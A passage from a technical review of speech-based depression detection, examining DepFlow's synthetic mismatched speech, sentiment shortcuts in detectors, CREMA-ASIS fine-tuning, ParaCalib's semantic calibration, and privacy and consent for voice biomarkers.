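L_total = L_sup + 0.2 L_id + 0.2 L_adv-spk + 0.1 L_adv-con

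L_id trains the speaker classifier, while L_adv-spk and L_adv-con apply gradient reversal to speaker identity and speech sounds.

The synthesiser takes a text, a speaker's voice and a depression embedding, and produces a mel-spectrogram, which another program converts into sound. It uses flow matching, a method that gradually turns random noise into a spectrogram. During training, the researchers take some noise z and a real spectrogram x₁ and draw a nearly straight path between them:

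x_t = (1 − (1 − σ_min)t) z + t x₁

At t = 0 this is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real spectrogram plus a trace of noise, whose size is σ_min. The direction of travel is the same at every point on the path:

u = x₁ − (1 − σ_min) z

The network learns to predict u from a point along the path, and training reduces the squared difference between its prediction and the true value. To generate new speech, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted directions.

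The depression embedding influences every stage of this process by scaling and shifting the synthesiser's internal features:

ĥ_i = γ_i h_i + β_i

Here h_i is the output of one block of the network, and a second, small network calculates the scale γ_i and the shift β_i from the depression embedding. Changing the severity can therefore affect the energy and pace of the whole utterance while the text stays the same.

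To control the severity, Li and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each participant's utterances, then averaged the participants at each of the five levels. This gave five "prototypes", which they scaled to the same length. They convert a desired PHQ-8 score s into a position on a scale from −1 to 1:

α(s) = (s − 12) / 12

A score of 0 becomes −1, 12 becomes 0 and 24 becomes 1. For scores that fall between two neighbouring prototypes p and q, they follow the arc from one to the other:

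slerp(p, q; τ) = [sin((1 − τ)θ) p + sin(τθ) q] / sin θ

where θ is the angle between the prototypes and τ is the fraction of the way from p to q. Only seven people in the whole corpus scored 20 or more, so the prototype for severe depression is an average of very few voices.

The researchers trained the synthesiser on VCTK, which contains recordings of 110 English speakers, and then adapted it to the DAIC-WOZ training and development interviews. A speech recogniser made errors on 13.9% of the words in the synthetic speech and 14.1% in the real recordings. Higher intended severity added silence and also changed the resonances that distinguish vowels.

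They also compared clips in pairs, and in 74% of pairs the clip with higher intended severity scored higher on a severity scale derived from the embeddings. However, the embeddings came from the same encoder that steers the synthesiser, so this result shows that the synthesiser follows the encoder but not that the voices sound depressed to listeners. Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that no clinician rated the voices.

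### What the encoder kept and what it removed

The table gives the encoder's results on DAIC-WOZ.

| What the test measured | Result | Reference point |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, AUC | 0.693 | 0.5 is guessing |
| Depression, macro-F1 | 0.591 | About 0.48 is guessing |
| Depression, accuracy | 0.638 | 0.702 for always answering "not depressed" |
| Speaker, equal error rate | 0.355 | 0.5 is guessing |
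| Verbal content, R² | 0.21 | 0 is no linear prediction |

The encoder would get exactly this accuracy and macro-F1 if it identified 7 of the 14 depressed test participants and wrongly flagged 10 of the other 33. With only 47 test participants, the AUC has a 95% margin of error of about 0.17, so the encoder is probably better than chance, but it is unclear by how much.

The equal error rate measures how often the embeddings give the wrong answer about whether two utterances have the same speaker, at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. The rate was 35.5%, so the embeddings still carry some information about identity, but much less than a speaker recognition system would need.

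The verbal content result needs more caution because the adversary's target was a sound label, not the words or their sentiment. HuBERT assigned each frame of an utterance to a category of sound, and the researchers kept only the most common category as the label for the whole utterance. "I see my niece each week" and "I feel too weak to sleep" might both get the label for an "ee" sound. An encoder could remove all information about that label and still represent the difference between a pleasant remark and an unhappy one.

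The probe result mentioned earlier, an R² of 0.21, covers HuBERT's average features for each utterance. Li and colleagues did not report a probe for sentiment, which would have been a more relevant check. If sentiment remains in those features, the synthesiser could learn to associate some of what makes a voice "depressed" with the way people talk about unhappy things.

An adversary could be trained directly on sentiment. *Maestro-EVC* (2025), a system that changes the emotion of a recorded voice, uses gradient reversal to remove verbal content from its representation of emotion. Without this step, the converted speech was less expressive and kept the words less accurately. But *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) warns that making a representation completely independent of the speaker and the words would lose important details of intonation and rhythm,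 which depend partly on the sentence. An adversary that removed all information about sentiment could also remove vocal evidence of depression, because depressed people talk more negatively. Training it separately within the depressed and non-depressed groups would reduce this risk.

### The synthetic training set

Li and colleagues used the sentiment labels from their audit to sort remarks in the training transcripts into two banks, one positive or neutral and the other negative. They synthesised speech in the training participants' own voices, setting the depression embedding to each person's PHQ-8 score. They used positive or neutral text for the depressed voices and mostly positive text for the healthy ones. With real recordings added, the training set had 5,760 utterances, half of them from depressed people.

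To represent every severity level, the researchers generated different amounts of speech per person: 13 utterances for people at the lowest level, 34 for mild, 2 for moderate, 91 for moderately severe and 194 for severe. The few severely depressed participants therefore supplied a large share of the synthetic depressed speech. A detector could learn to recognise those few voices, which would not help it detect depression in new people.

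Adding positive and neutral speech to both groups does not necessarily break the link between sentiment and the label. Suppose that half of each group's 2,880 utterances were synthetic and none of those were negative. At the rates found in the audit, the real half would contain about 521 negative utterances from depressed people (36.2% of 1,440) and 435 from healthy people (30.2% of 1,440). Negative utterances would be half as common as without synthetic speech, but each would still have the same 54.5% chance of coming from a depressed person.

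The link would change if the synthetic shares differed. If 60% of the depressed group's utterances were synthetic and the healthy group's share stayed at half, negative words would be almost unrelated to the label. At 70%, a negative utterance would be more likely to come from a healthy person, and the detector could learn the opposite shortcut. Li and colleagues do not report the final mix of sentiment, so readers can't tell which case applied.

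The set also lacks synthetic examples of healthy voices saying negative things, which would teach a detector not to flag healthy people for complaining. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) describes a speech synthesis system for dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech hard to articulate. The system converts impaired speech to healthy speakers' voices and healthy speech to impaired speakers' voices, so that neither group's voices appear with only one kind of articulation.

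*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes another option, in which developers create matched pairs of recordings and penalise a model whenever its prediction changes between them. For depression, the pair would be the same voice saying something cheerful and something gloomy. The training error would become

L = L_depression + μ (f(x) − f(x′))²

where f(x) and f(x′) are the detector's scores for the two recordings and μ sets the size of the penalty. This targets the shortcut more directly than extra examples do, but a detector can also reduce the penalty by ignoring genuine vocal changes if the synthesiser alters the voice along with the words.

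### Whether the detectors stopped using sentiment

Li and colleagues added the synthetic speech to the training data of three detectors. DepAudioNet uses spectrograms, and HAREN-CTC uses WavLM features. NUSD uses spectrograms and pitch, and tries to remove speaker identity. *Non-uniform Speaker Disentanglement For Depression Detection From Raw Speech Signals* (2023) introduced NUSD's method, which applies gradient reversal more strongly to some layers than others because layers may differ in how much they represent the speaker.

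For comparison, the researchers gave the detectors speech that CosyVoice 2, a general voice-cloning system, generated from the same kind of text. The table shows macro-F1 on the 47 test participants, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Detector | No added speech | DepFlow | General voice cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepAudioNet | 0.482 (0.042) | 0.526 (0.023) | 0.459 (0.064) |
| NUSD | 0.514 (0.046) | 0.577 (0.035) | 0.485 (0.038) |
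| HAREN-CTC | 0.525 (0.035) | 0.551 (0.028) | 0.510 (0.033) |

DepFlow raised the scores of all three detectors, by 9%, 12% and 5% of their original values, while general voice cloning slightly lowered them. Each extra depressed person found raises a score by roughly 0.03, so the gains amount to only one or two people. Most of the paper's numbers are consistent with five training runs per result. If there were five, t-tests give p-values of about 0.09 for DepAudioNet, 0.04 for NUSD and 0.23 for HAREN-CTC. These p-values account for variation between runs, but not for the larger uncertainty from testing on 47 people.

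All three detectors also still missed more than half of the depressed participants, although sensitivity rose from 35% to 42% for DepAudioNet, from 30% to 47% for NUSD and from 39% to 40% for HAREN-CTC. DepAudioNet reached higher sensitivity with rival methods: 66% with Mixup, which blends pairs of training examples, and 63% with FrAUG, which varies how finely the software divides the sound into frames. General voice cloning also produced higher sensitivity than DepFlow for two of the three detectors.

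Those methods also flagged more healthy people. With mixup, DepAudioNet's specificity was only 42%, against 67% with DepFlow. DepFlow raised Youden's J, which combines sensitivity and specificity, from 0.01 to 0.09 for DepAudioNet, from 0.05 to 0.17 for NUSD and from 0.06 to 0.11 for HAREN-CTC. FrAUG did slightly better than DepFlow with DepAudioNet, at 0.12. DepFlow's advantage is therefore mainly a better balance between missed cases and false alarms. This is useful, but the paper's motivating example is a depressed person whom the detector misses because they talk cheerfully, and sensitivity matters most for that person.

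Li and colleagues take the gains as a sign that the detectors relied less on sentiment. Their test cannot establish this, because it used ordinary interviews, included no masked-depression condition, and did not score positive and negative speech separately. As with reweighting, a detector that stopped using sentiment could score lower on such interviews, so its score would rise only if it also learned more from the voice.

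The pattern across detectors does not fit the explanation well either. HAREN-CTC has the most access to words, through WavLM, so it should have had the strongest sentiment shortcut and gained the most from losing it. Instead it gained the least, while the two spectrogram-based detectors, which have much less access to words, gained more. The differences in gain are too small to rule the explanation out, but they do not support it.

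Another possibility is that the detectors learned from the synthetic speech what DepFlow's encoder had already learned about depressed voices. The encoder's macro-F1 of 0.591 was higher than any of the three detectors', even after they trained on the synthetic speech. The synthesiser used the encoder's representation of depression to produce thousands of clear examples, from which a weaker detector could learn. This would help spectrogram-based detectors at least as much as one that already uses WavLM, regardless of the words spoken.

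The comparison with general voice cloning does not separate these explanations. Li and colleagues argue that general cloning failed because it does not reproduce the vocal signs of depression. But Polle and colleagues found that most of the depression signal survived cloning by eight systems, including CosyVoice 2. They also used CosyVoice 2 to clone 10,000 English speakers into Japanese. A classifier trained on the clones detected depression in real Japanese speech with an AUC of 0.614, compared with 0.593 for one trained on the original English. The gain was modest, and the clones spoke translations of the original words, which tend to preserve the signal better than new text does. DepFlow's synthesiser had also been trained on DAIC-WOZ, so its output may simply have resembled the test recordings more closely.

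The experiments do not include a version in which DepFlow's voices speak text with the usual mix of sentiment for each group. If that version improved the detectors just as much, the disagreement between words and voice would not be the cause. The researchers had already sorted the negative remarks needed for such a test. They accept that their results do not prove causation, but argue that the gains in several measures provide "converging evidence" that the detectors rely less on the words. However, the measures come from the same predictions on the same 47 people, so their agreement adds little support.

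### Teaching a model to judge words and voice separately

CREMA-ASIS, the synthetic emotion dataset in which a sad voice may say something positive, offers a better test of whether training on mismatched speech can work. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three audio-language models on 65,534 of its clips, along with recordings from two existing emotion datasets. They asked the models to identify both the emotion of the voice and the sentiment of the words in each clip. The training clips included both matching and mismatched combinations, so the models could not learn that the two cues always disagree.

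The table gives accuracy on 5,879 test clips, which used different actors and different sentences.

| Model | Voice: before | Voice: after | Words: before | Words: after | Both right: before | Both right: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 35.6% | 78.3% | 66.9% | 87.6% | 20.7% | 68.3% |
| Kimi-Audio | 42.1% | 75.2% | 72.2% | 89.6% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 42.6% | 75.1% | 78.0% | 90.2% | 32.0% | 67.8% |

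All three models improved greatly at recognising vocal emotion without getting worse at understanding the words, and their ability to transcribe speech stayed about the same. In Qwen2-Audio, information about vocal emotion had faded in the later layers, but it was much better preserved after training. A probe's accuracy in the last layer rose from 59% to 75%.

The final columns suggest that the two judgements became more independent. If a model's errors on the voice were independent of its errors on the words, the share of clips with both answers right would be the product of the two accuracies. For Qwen2-Audio after training, that product is 0.783 × 0.876, or 68.6%, close to the observed 68.3%. Before training, the product was 23.8% and the observed figure was 20.7%. The other models show the same change. These figures are averages over all combinations of voice and words, and Chen and colleagues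 do not give separate results after training for cases such as a sad voice with positive words.

The fine-tuned models scored 75% to 78% on vocal emotion, which is also higher than the 64.6% that the three listeners scored on a sample of the clips. The models may have learned to detect subtle emotion, but may also have learned quirks of the synthesiser or of acted speech. Chen and colleagues note that their clips could contain artefacts that people cannot hear.

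Results on other recordings were much weaker. The researchers tested the models on Chen and colleagues' LISTEN benchmark, after removing clips from sources they had used in training. On 1,123 questions about vocal emotion, Qwen2-Audio improved from 51.5% to 57.0% and Audio Flamingo 3 from 60.7% to 62.0%, while Kimi-Audio fell from 51.6% to 48.1%. Kimi-Audio may have declined because its developers had originally trained it on some of the datasets in LISTEN, and fine-tuning moved it away from them. The largest gain was 5.5 points, compared with 42.7 on the synthetic clips.

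On LISTEN's questions about the words, Qwen2-Audio's score rose from 40.9% to 47.0%, but Kimi-Audio's fell from 56.5% to 33.0% and Audio Flamingo 3's from 50.8% to 47.9%. Many of the labels for these questions seem to describe the voice rather than the words. For example, "Somebody please call 911" is labelled as happiness. The researchers also compared the models' answers with a text-only language model's judgements of the transcripts. Agreement rose for all three models, and Kimi-Audio's went from 59.4% to 73.1%. The text model is not always right, but its judgements are probably a fairer standard than labels based on how the actors sounded.

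Results on MELD, a collection of television dialogue, were also mixed. Emotion accuracy rose by 1.1 points for Qwen2-Audio, 1.5 for Audio Flamingo 3 and 19.4 for Kimi-Audio, but Audio Flamingo 3 became 2.6 points worse at judging sentiment. The fine-tuning data included other MELD clips, so these gains are not evidence of transfer to a new source.

A model's design can also make it more robust to mismatched speech, without mismatched training data. In *When Tone and Words Disagree*, Huang, Lv and colleagues (2026) built an emotion model that takes voice features from speech-generation software and word features from Whisper as separate inputs. After training on ordinary emotion datasets, it identified the vocal emotion in 59.4% of 378 mismatched synthetic clips, compared with 47.3% for a model using Whisper alone and 29.2% for one using the voice features alone. Always choosing the most common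 emotion would score 22%. On two ordinary datasets, in Italian and German, the combined model did slightly worse than the Whisper model.

That design alone would not remove a sentiment shortcut from a depression detector. If the detector were trained on DAIC-WOZ, a separate input for words would make their link with the label even easier to learn. The more useful feature of Chen and colleagues' approach is a separate label for the voice. Depression datasets have only one label per person, and nobody has recorded how depressed each participant's voice sounds regardless of the words.

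### An experiment that would test both methods

A proper test of DepFlow would change the sentiment of the added speech while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could train the same detectors on five sets of data:

| Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original recordings | Starting point |
| Original recordings, reweighted by sentiment | Shows whether synthetic speech is necessary |
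| Added DepFlow speech with each group's usual mix of sentiment | Measures the effect of the synthetic voices |
| Added DepFlow speech with the published mix | Measures the effect of cheerful depressed voices |
| Added DepFlow speech that makes sentiment unrelated to the label | Adds healthy voices saying negative things |

The three synthetic sets should use the same voices, severity settings, and number of utterances per person, so that any difference between them comes from the text.

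The test should use real recordings of new people, with diagnoses from clinicians. Each person would describe something pleasant and something unpleasant. The most informative AUC would compare depressed people's pleasant stories with healthy people's unpleasant ones, because a detector that relied on sentiment would rank many of these pairs in the wrong order. With 100 people in each group, an AUC of 0.70 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.07. Researchers could also compare depressed people who have high camouflaging scores with those who have low ones, as proposed earlier.

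The topic affects people's voices as well as their words, so the experiment would also need the neutral re-synthesis test described earlier. If training on mismatched speech had weakened the shortcut, the detector's AUC on the re-synthesised speech should move towards 0.5, while its AUC on the real pleasant and unpleasant stories should stay the same or improve. If both AUCs stayed the same and only the score on ordinary interviews rose, the synthetic voices would have helped for some other reason.

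The same test recordings could be used to evaluate the CREMA-ASIS method. Researchers would take two copies of an audio-language model, fine-tune one on CREMA-ASIS, and then train both to detect depression from the same clinical recordings. Limiting this second stage of training to the internal features that predict vocal emotion would make it harder for the model to start relying on the words again. The comparison would show whether learning to separate acted emotion from words helps with detecting depression, which is quieter and less consistent than an actor's sadness.

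Clinicians should also judge a sample of the DepFlow voices without knowing the intended severity. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check on the mismatched emotion clips, in which a panel of 12 people listened to every clip and discarded those where the vocal emotion was weak, ambiguous or overshadowed by the words. Depression is harder to hear than anger, so clinicians might disagree or reject most of the DepFlow clips. Either result would be a reason to doubt that a detector can learn what depression sounds like from the synthetic voices.

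### Risks of synthesising depressed speech

Li and colleagues warn that people could fabricate recordings with software that can make a particular person sound depressed. Someone could, for example, submit a false recording to an insurer or a court. They also mention psychological harm and the danger of reinforcing cultural stereotypes about how depressed people sound. Stereotyping could affect the detectors too, because DepFlow learned its depressed voice from a few dozen English-speaking participants, and a detector trained on thousands of copies of that voice may become worse at recognising people whose depression sounds different.

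They recommend informed consent, careful handling of sensitive recordings, transparent governance, and safeguards such as watermarks that identify synthetic speech. Consent is a particular problem for existing corpora, because people who agreed to let researchers study an interview may not have expected software to generate new sentences in their voices.

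## Whether a detector should use the words at all

Researchers disagree about what a depression detector should do with the words in a recording. Some want to remove their influence, so that the voice provides independent evidence. Others use the words openly, because negative moods and thoughts are symptoms of depression. A more recent proposal is to use the words to interpret the voice, since a long pause may mean something different when someone is describing a bereavement than when they are trying to remember a date.

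### Keeping the words out

Kintsugi tested an early version of its software on people who answered "How was your day?" Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) report the test in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*. They describe the voice as a "purely physiologic biometric" and argue that it avoids the biases of software that interprets what people say. In the DepFlow paper, Li and colleagues give a different reason for relying on the voice: words mislead when people mask their depression.

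Another good reason to leave out the words is that a clinician has usually heard them already. Suppose 20% of patients are depressed, and gloomy remarks like a patient's are twice as common among depressed people as among others. Hearing the remarks raises the odds of depression from 1:4 to 2:4, a probability of 33%. If a voice detector flags the patient because of the same remarks, the clinician learns nothing new. But a clinician who believes the detector judged only the voice might double the odds again to 4:4, a probability of 50%.

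Some software has very little access to the words. *Validating the efficacy and value proposition of mental fitness vocal biomarkers* (Larsen, Murton and colleagues, 2024) tested a Sonde Health app that averages eight measures, such as pitch variability and pause length, without machine learning. Among 104 psychiatric outpatients, the risk of moderate or severe symptoms was 1.53 times as high with a 30-second recording in the app's worst range as with one in its best range (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 2.14). Averaging two weeks of recordings raised the ratio to 2.00. The result is not specific to depression, because the symptoms also included those of anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress.

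Kintsugi's claim is harder to accept. People's answers to "How was your day?" differ in sentiment, and a later Kintsugi model lost a substantial part of its accuracy when cloned voices all read the same passage. Kintsugi's closing statement described listening to the "how" of speech, "not just the 'what'", which suggests that the words mattered too.

Ignoring the words would not remove bias either. In the study by Mazur and colleagues, the software detected 74.0% of women who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, but only 59.3% of men who did. Among people who scored below 10, it correctly cleared 83.9% of men and 68.9% of women. The researchers suggest that such software may wrongly associate masculine voices with a lower risk of depression.

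### Using the words openly

The primary-care study by Chen and colleagues shows how well an open analysis of transcripts can work. They compared GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter language model, with a simple classifier based on LIWC word counts. Both received transcripts of everything patients and staff said.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are depressed, and recall is the share of depressed patients whom the model flags. Random ranking would score about 0.228, the share of patients who were depressed (253 of 1,108).

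| Model | Words from | AUPRC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | Patients and staff | 0.510 | 0.774 |
| GPT-OSS | Patients only | 0.483 | 0.736 |
| GPT-OSS | Staff only | 0.476 | 0.743 |
| Word counts | Patients and staff | 0.500 | 0.742 |
| Word counts | Patients only | 0.278 | 0.557 |
| Word counts | Staff only | 0.255 | 0.534 |

An AUPRC of 0.510 is a little over twice the score expected from guessing. At the threshold the researchers chose, GPT-OSS found 187 of the 253 depressed patients and wrongly flagged about 283 of the other 855. Its recall was 74% and its precision 40%. For comparison, Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which primary-care doctors recognised about 50% of depressed patients, with a precision of 42%. The model's figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the threshold using the same visits.

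The word-count classifier scored almost as well and is easier to inspect. Words about sadness, mental health and substance use raised its estimate of depression, while positive words and mentions of family or leisure lowered it. If a patient's score was high because they had talked about a funeral, a clinician could see that and discount the score.

GPT-OSS did about as well from the staff's words alone as from the patients' words alone. Staff may talk differently because they already know or suspect that a patient is depressed, in which case the model's output partly reflects their judgement. The model would then be least useful for the patients whom doctors overlook. Testing it on visits in which nobody mentioned depression would show how much it adds to the staff's judgement.

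The separate word-count results for patients and staff may also contain an error. According to the published averages, positive words made up about 13% of what patients said but less than 3% of everything said in the visits. Patients produced about 44% of the transcript, so their positive words alone should make up nearly 6% of the total. The drop from 0.500 to 0.278 may therefore be partly due to how the researchers processed the transcripts.

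In *AI-Powered Early Diagnosis of Mental Health Disorders from Real-World Clinical Conversations*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) tested transcript-based models against diagnoses from structured clinical interviews, a stronger standard than questionnaire scores. All 553 participants answered the same five questions, about the previous day, a recent difficulty, how they coped with it, another unpleasant event and a positive one. The best models were more than 80% accurate for depressive episodes, anxiety disorders and post-traumatic stress disorder, though how good that is depends on how common each diagnosis was.

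In *Emotion-Guided Graph Attention Networks for Speech-Based Depression Detection under Emotion-Inducting Tasks* (2025), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues build sentiment into the detector itself. They recorded 70 adolescents with depression and 70 without. Each participant read a negative, a neutral and a positive passage, and described three pictures with the same range of moods.

The researchers gave every utterance two sentiment labels, one from an emotion classifier that analysed the audio and one from a Chinese sentiment dictionary applied to the transcript. The network processes the audio and text separately. In each, it combines information from two utterances only if they have the same positive or negative label:

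α̂_ij = α_ij if s_i = s_j ≠ 0, and 0 otherwise

Here s_i is the label of utterance i, with 0 for neutral, and α_ij is the weight the network would otherwise give utterance j when processing utterance i. As written, the rule also sets a neutral utterance's weight on itself to zero, so the labels determine which utterances contribute.

The system identified 87.1% of participants correctly, compared with 68.7% for a version that connected every utterance to every other. The sentiment labels probably helped less than that gap suggests, because a standard transformer network without the rule scored between 82.8% and 85.6% from the same audio and text. The fully connected version may have trained badly, since its accuracy varied widely between test groups, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points.

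Zhou and colleagues justify using sentiment by citing earlier research in which depressed people interpreted neutral material more negatively. Their network's attention patterns in the text suggested that depressed participants described the neutral picture in more negative terms. If so, negative wording is part of what the system should detect, and using it is not a shortcut.

### Using the words to interpret the voice

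The group behind DepFlow has also argued for keeping the words. Before DepFlow, *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech* (Li, Chng and Guan, 2025) introduced a detector called HAREN-CTC. It uses the deeper layers of WavLM, which represent more of the meaning, to select useful information from the shallower, more acoustic layers. The aim was to interpret vocal patterns "in semantic context". The group later used DepFlow's synthetic speech to try to make three detectors, including HAREN-CTC, less dependent on sentiment.

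Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ParaCalib*, take the idea further. They argue that the same slow, quiet delivery could reflect depression, hesitation or simply the subject under discussion, so a detector needs to know what the person is saying. Their system works in three stages:

1. An audio-language model, Qwen3-Omni-Captioner, receives one utterance and writes a description of both its content and its delivery.
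2. A language model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, turns the description into seven scores. Five describe pitch variability, speaking rate, rhythm, pauses and vocal energy, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The sixth rates "depression-related paralinguistic evidence" from 0 to 100, and the seventh is the model's confidence in that rating. ("Paralinguistic" refers to how someone speaks rather than what they say.)
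3. A small neural network pools the scores from all of a person's utterances and estimates whether that person is depressed.

The pooled result is a weighted average:

z = Σ α_i x_i

where x_i contains the seven scores for utterance i, and α_i is the weight that the network learns to give it. Only the third stage learns from depression labels. The first two models come ready-made and receive no information about anyone's diagnosis.

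The researchers compared this system with others that used the same kind of final network but different inputs. The table gives their AUCs.

| Input | DAIC-WOZ | MODMA |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM features | 0.466 | 0.765 |
| Transcripts | 0.735 | Not tested |
| Seven scores, with the words removed from the descriptions | 0.779 | 0.692 |
| Full descriptions, converted directly into numbers | 0.771 | 0.943 |
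| Seven scores from the full descriptions | 0.833 | 0.964 |

On DAIC-WOZ, the scores from descriptions without the words kept 84% of the full system's above-chance AUC. On MODMA they kept only 41%, so the system depended much more on the content there. Li and colleagues accept that the system combines words and voice "rather than isolating a purely acoustic marker".

The DAIC-WOZ ranking is uncertain. With 47 test participants, an AUC of 0.833 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14. The choice of final network also affected the AUC more than removing the words did. When the researchers gave the same seven scores to five other networks, the AUCs ranged from 0.457 to 0.737.

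The transcript result is also a weak baseline, because it came from a small general-purpose sentence encoder. More than half of the combinations Lin tested on the DAIC-WOZ interviews scored higher. Li and colleagues had no transcripts for MODMA, although speech recognition could have produced them, so nobody knows whether the words alone would come close to 0.964.

One result counts against the idea that the system only detects gloomy wording. When the researchers based the scores on transcripts and standard acoustic measurements instead of the descriptions, the AUC on DAIC-WOZ was only 0.642, much worse than with the descriptions, even though the scoring model was given all the words. The descriptions may contain useful information about the voice that the measurements missed, or they may summarise the content in a form that is easier to score.

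Deleting the speaker's words from a description may not remove their influence on it. The researchers asked a language model to delete quotations, topics and meanings from each description and keep details of tone, pitch, pace and pauses, but the captioner had already processed the words. If someone said "I can't sleep", the captioner might have described the voice as "weary" partly because of the remark, and "weary" would remain after the editing. Two graduate researchers judged that 18 of 20 descriptions fitted the sound of the voice, but the sample was small, and anyone who understands the recording could be influenced by the words in the same way.

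### What the context test measured

Li and colleagues also tested directly whether content affects how the scoring model rates vocal evidence. For each of 100 utterances by 66 people, they gave the model the same description of the voice alone, with context unrelated to depression, or with context related to it.

The model was instructed to base its "paralinguistic evidence" rating on vocal patterns, but depression-related context raised the rating by an average of 8.6 points out of 100 compared with unrelated context (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 10.6). Ratings with unrelated context were almost the same as with no context. Li and colleagues call the result "direct evidence of semantic calibration", meaning that the model interpreted the same voice differently depending on the content.

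If the model used a sentiment shortcut, adding points whenever the content sounded depressing, the rating would also rise while the account of the voice stayed the same. The test also does not separate sentiment from topic, since context about depression differs in both.

Bayes' rule shows what separates the two explanations. The combined evidence from words and voice is the product of two ratios:

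P(words, voice | depressed) / P(words, voice | healthy) = [P(words | depressed) / P(words | healthy)] × [P(voice | words, depressed) / P(voice | words, healthy)]

The first ratio on the right is the evidence from the words themselves. The second is the evidence from the voice, given what the person is talking about, and interpreting the voice in context means estimating this ratio. A detector that relies on a sentiment shortcut uses the first ratio instead, but its output is presented as evidence from the voice.

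Proper calibration could even lower the rating when the content is sad. Suppose that 60% of depressed people and 20% of healthy people sound flat when describing a holiday. A flat voice is then three times as common among depressed people. If the figures for describing a funeral are 70% and 50%, a flat voice is only 1.4 times as common among depressed people, because many healthy people sound flat too. For some vocal signs, the ratio might rise instead. These percentages are invented, and without real ones, an increase of 8.6 points cannot show that the model interpreted the voice correctly.

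### How to tell calibration from a shortcut

Li and colleagues could use their existing ratings to start testing whether the model was interpreting the voice. Ratings rose by 8.6 points on average, and the reported effect size implies that the increase had a standard deviation of about 10 across utterances. If the model was interpreting the voice, the increase should depend on how the description says the person sounded. If ratings rose about as much for flat voices as for lively ones, the model was probably just adding points for the content.

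A second test would need to cover the captioner, which the context test left out. Li and colleagues chose not to change the spoken words because synthetic speech might introduce artefacts. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the unchanged system on MODMA's recordings of participants reading aloud a fable and lists of words, since everyone says the same thing in them. A high AUC would show that the system can detect depression without differences in wording, though a low one would be harder to interpret, as with any reading task.

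Researchers could also filter the interview recordings to make the words unintelligible while keeping the melody, loudness and timing. If the captioner then described the same voices as less weary or sad, its earlier descriptions probably depended on the words. The researchers would need to filter cheerful and neutral remarks in the same way, to check that the filter itself was not changing the descriptions.

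Finally, researchers could test whether ParaCalib does better than a simple sum of separate evidence. They could train one model on the words and another on the voice, add the two scores, and compare the result with ParaCalib on new people. If the words help to interpret the voice, ParaCalib should do better, particularly among depressed people who talk about pleasant things and healthy people who talk about unpleasant ones. If the sum did just as well, there would be no need to suppose that ParaCalib uses the words to interpret the voice.

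### Privacy and consent

Developers often present voice analysis as more private than transcript analysis. Larsen and colleagues argue that acoustic measures raise "comparatively minimal privacy concerns" because they do not require speech recognition. That is reasonable if the software keeps only a few numbers, such as average pause length. The researchers did not use transcripts, but the app in their study still transcribed people's voice journals and stored the text for users to read.

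A detector can use a speaker's words without transcribing them. Abramenko and colleagues, for example, trained part of their Kintsugi audio model, which produces no transcript, to imitate a text model. This raised its AUC from 0.771 to 0.788, almost the same as the 0.789 of a system that used real transcripts.

A voice is also sensitive whatever the person says, because it can identify them. The review *Listening to the Mind* describes vocal data as biometric identifiers, which count as personal data under European data protection law. It calls for explicit consent that people can withdraw and a right to have their recordings erased. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 articles, found concerns that continuous recording can feel like surveillance to caregivers as well as patients. A stored recording reveals both the person's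 voice and what they said, while a transcript without names reveals only the words.

Researchers can reduce some of these risks by keeping the data on their own computers. Chen and colleagues chose a language model they could run locally so that they did not have to send transcripts of medical visits to an outside company. Li and colleagues did the same with ParaCalib's recordings and descriptions. This protects the data from third parties, but patients may still not know what the software is analysing.

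People cannot tell from the term "voice biomarker" whether software analyses their words. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* includes a sentiment score for the words among its "voice features", whereas Mazur and colleagues use the term for something that does not depend on content. Someone who agrees to an analysis of their voice may not expect software to use what they say about their marriage or job. A consent form should therefore state whether the words can affect the result, even if nobody ever sees a transcript. This matters most for software that runs unnoticed during a call, which is how Chang described Kintsugi's software.

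### When sentiment is a shortcut

Whether sentiment is a shortcut depends partly on what the developers claim.

| Claim | When sentiment is a shortcut | Evidence that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The system judges the voice | Whenever it affects the result | Accuracy when everyone says the same words |
| The system judges words and voice together | Only if its link with depression does not hold in use | Accuracy in the setting where people will use it |
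| The system uses words to interpret the voice | If negative words add points regardless of the voice | Better accuracy than adding separate scores for words and voice |

By this standard, ParaCalib is best described as assessing words and voice together, because Li and colleagues have not yet shown that it uses one to interpret the other.

Even when the claims about a detector are honest, the link between sentiment and depression still has to hold where people use it. Developers have reason to check this only if they know that the model uses sentiment. They can then measure how much sentiment differs between depressed and non-depressed people in a new setting, and retrain the model if the difference has changed.

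A screening tool would probably be most useful if it gave clinicians separate scores for the words and the voice. They could then see when a patient uses cheerful words but sounds depressed, and avoid counting the same remarks twice. The voice score would have to stay accurate when the words change, a harder standard than most published detectors have had to meet.
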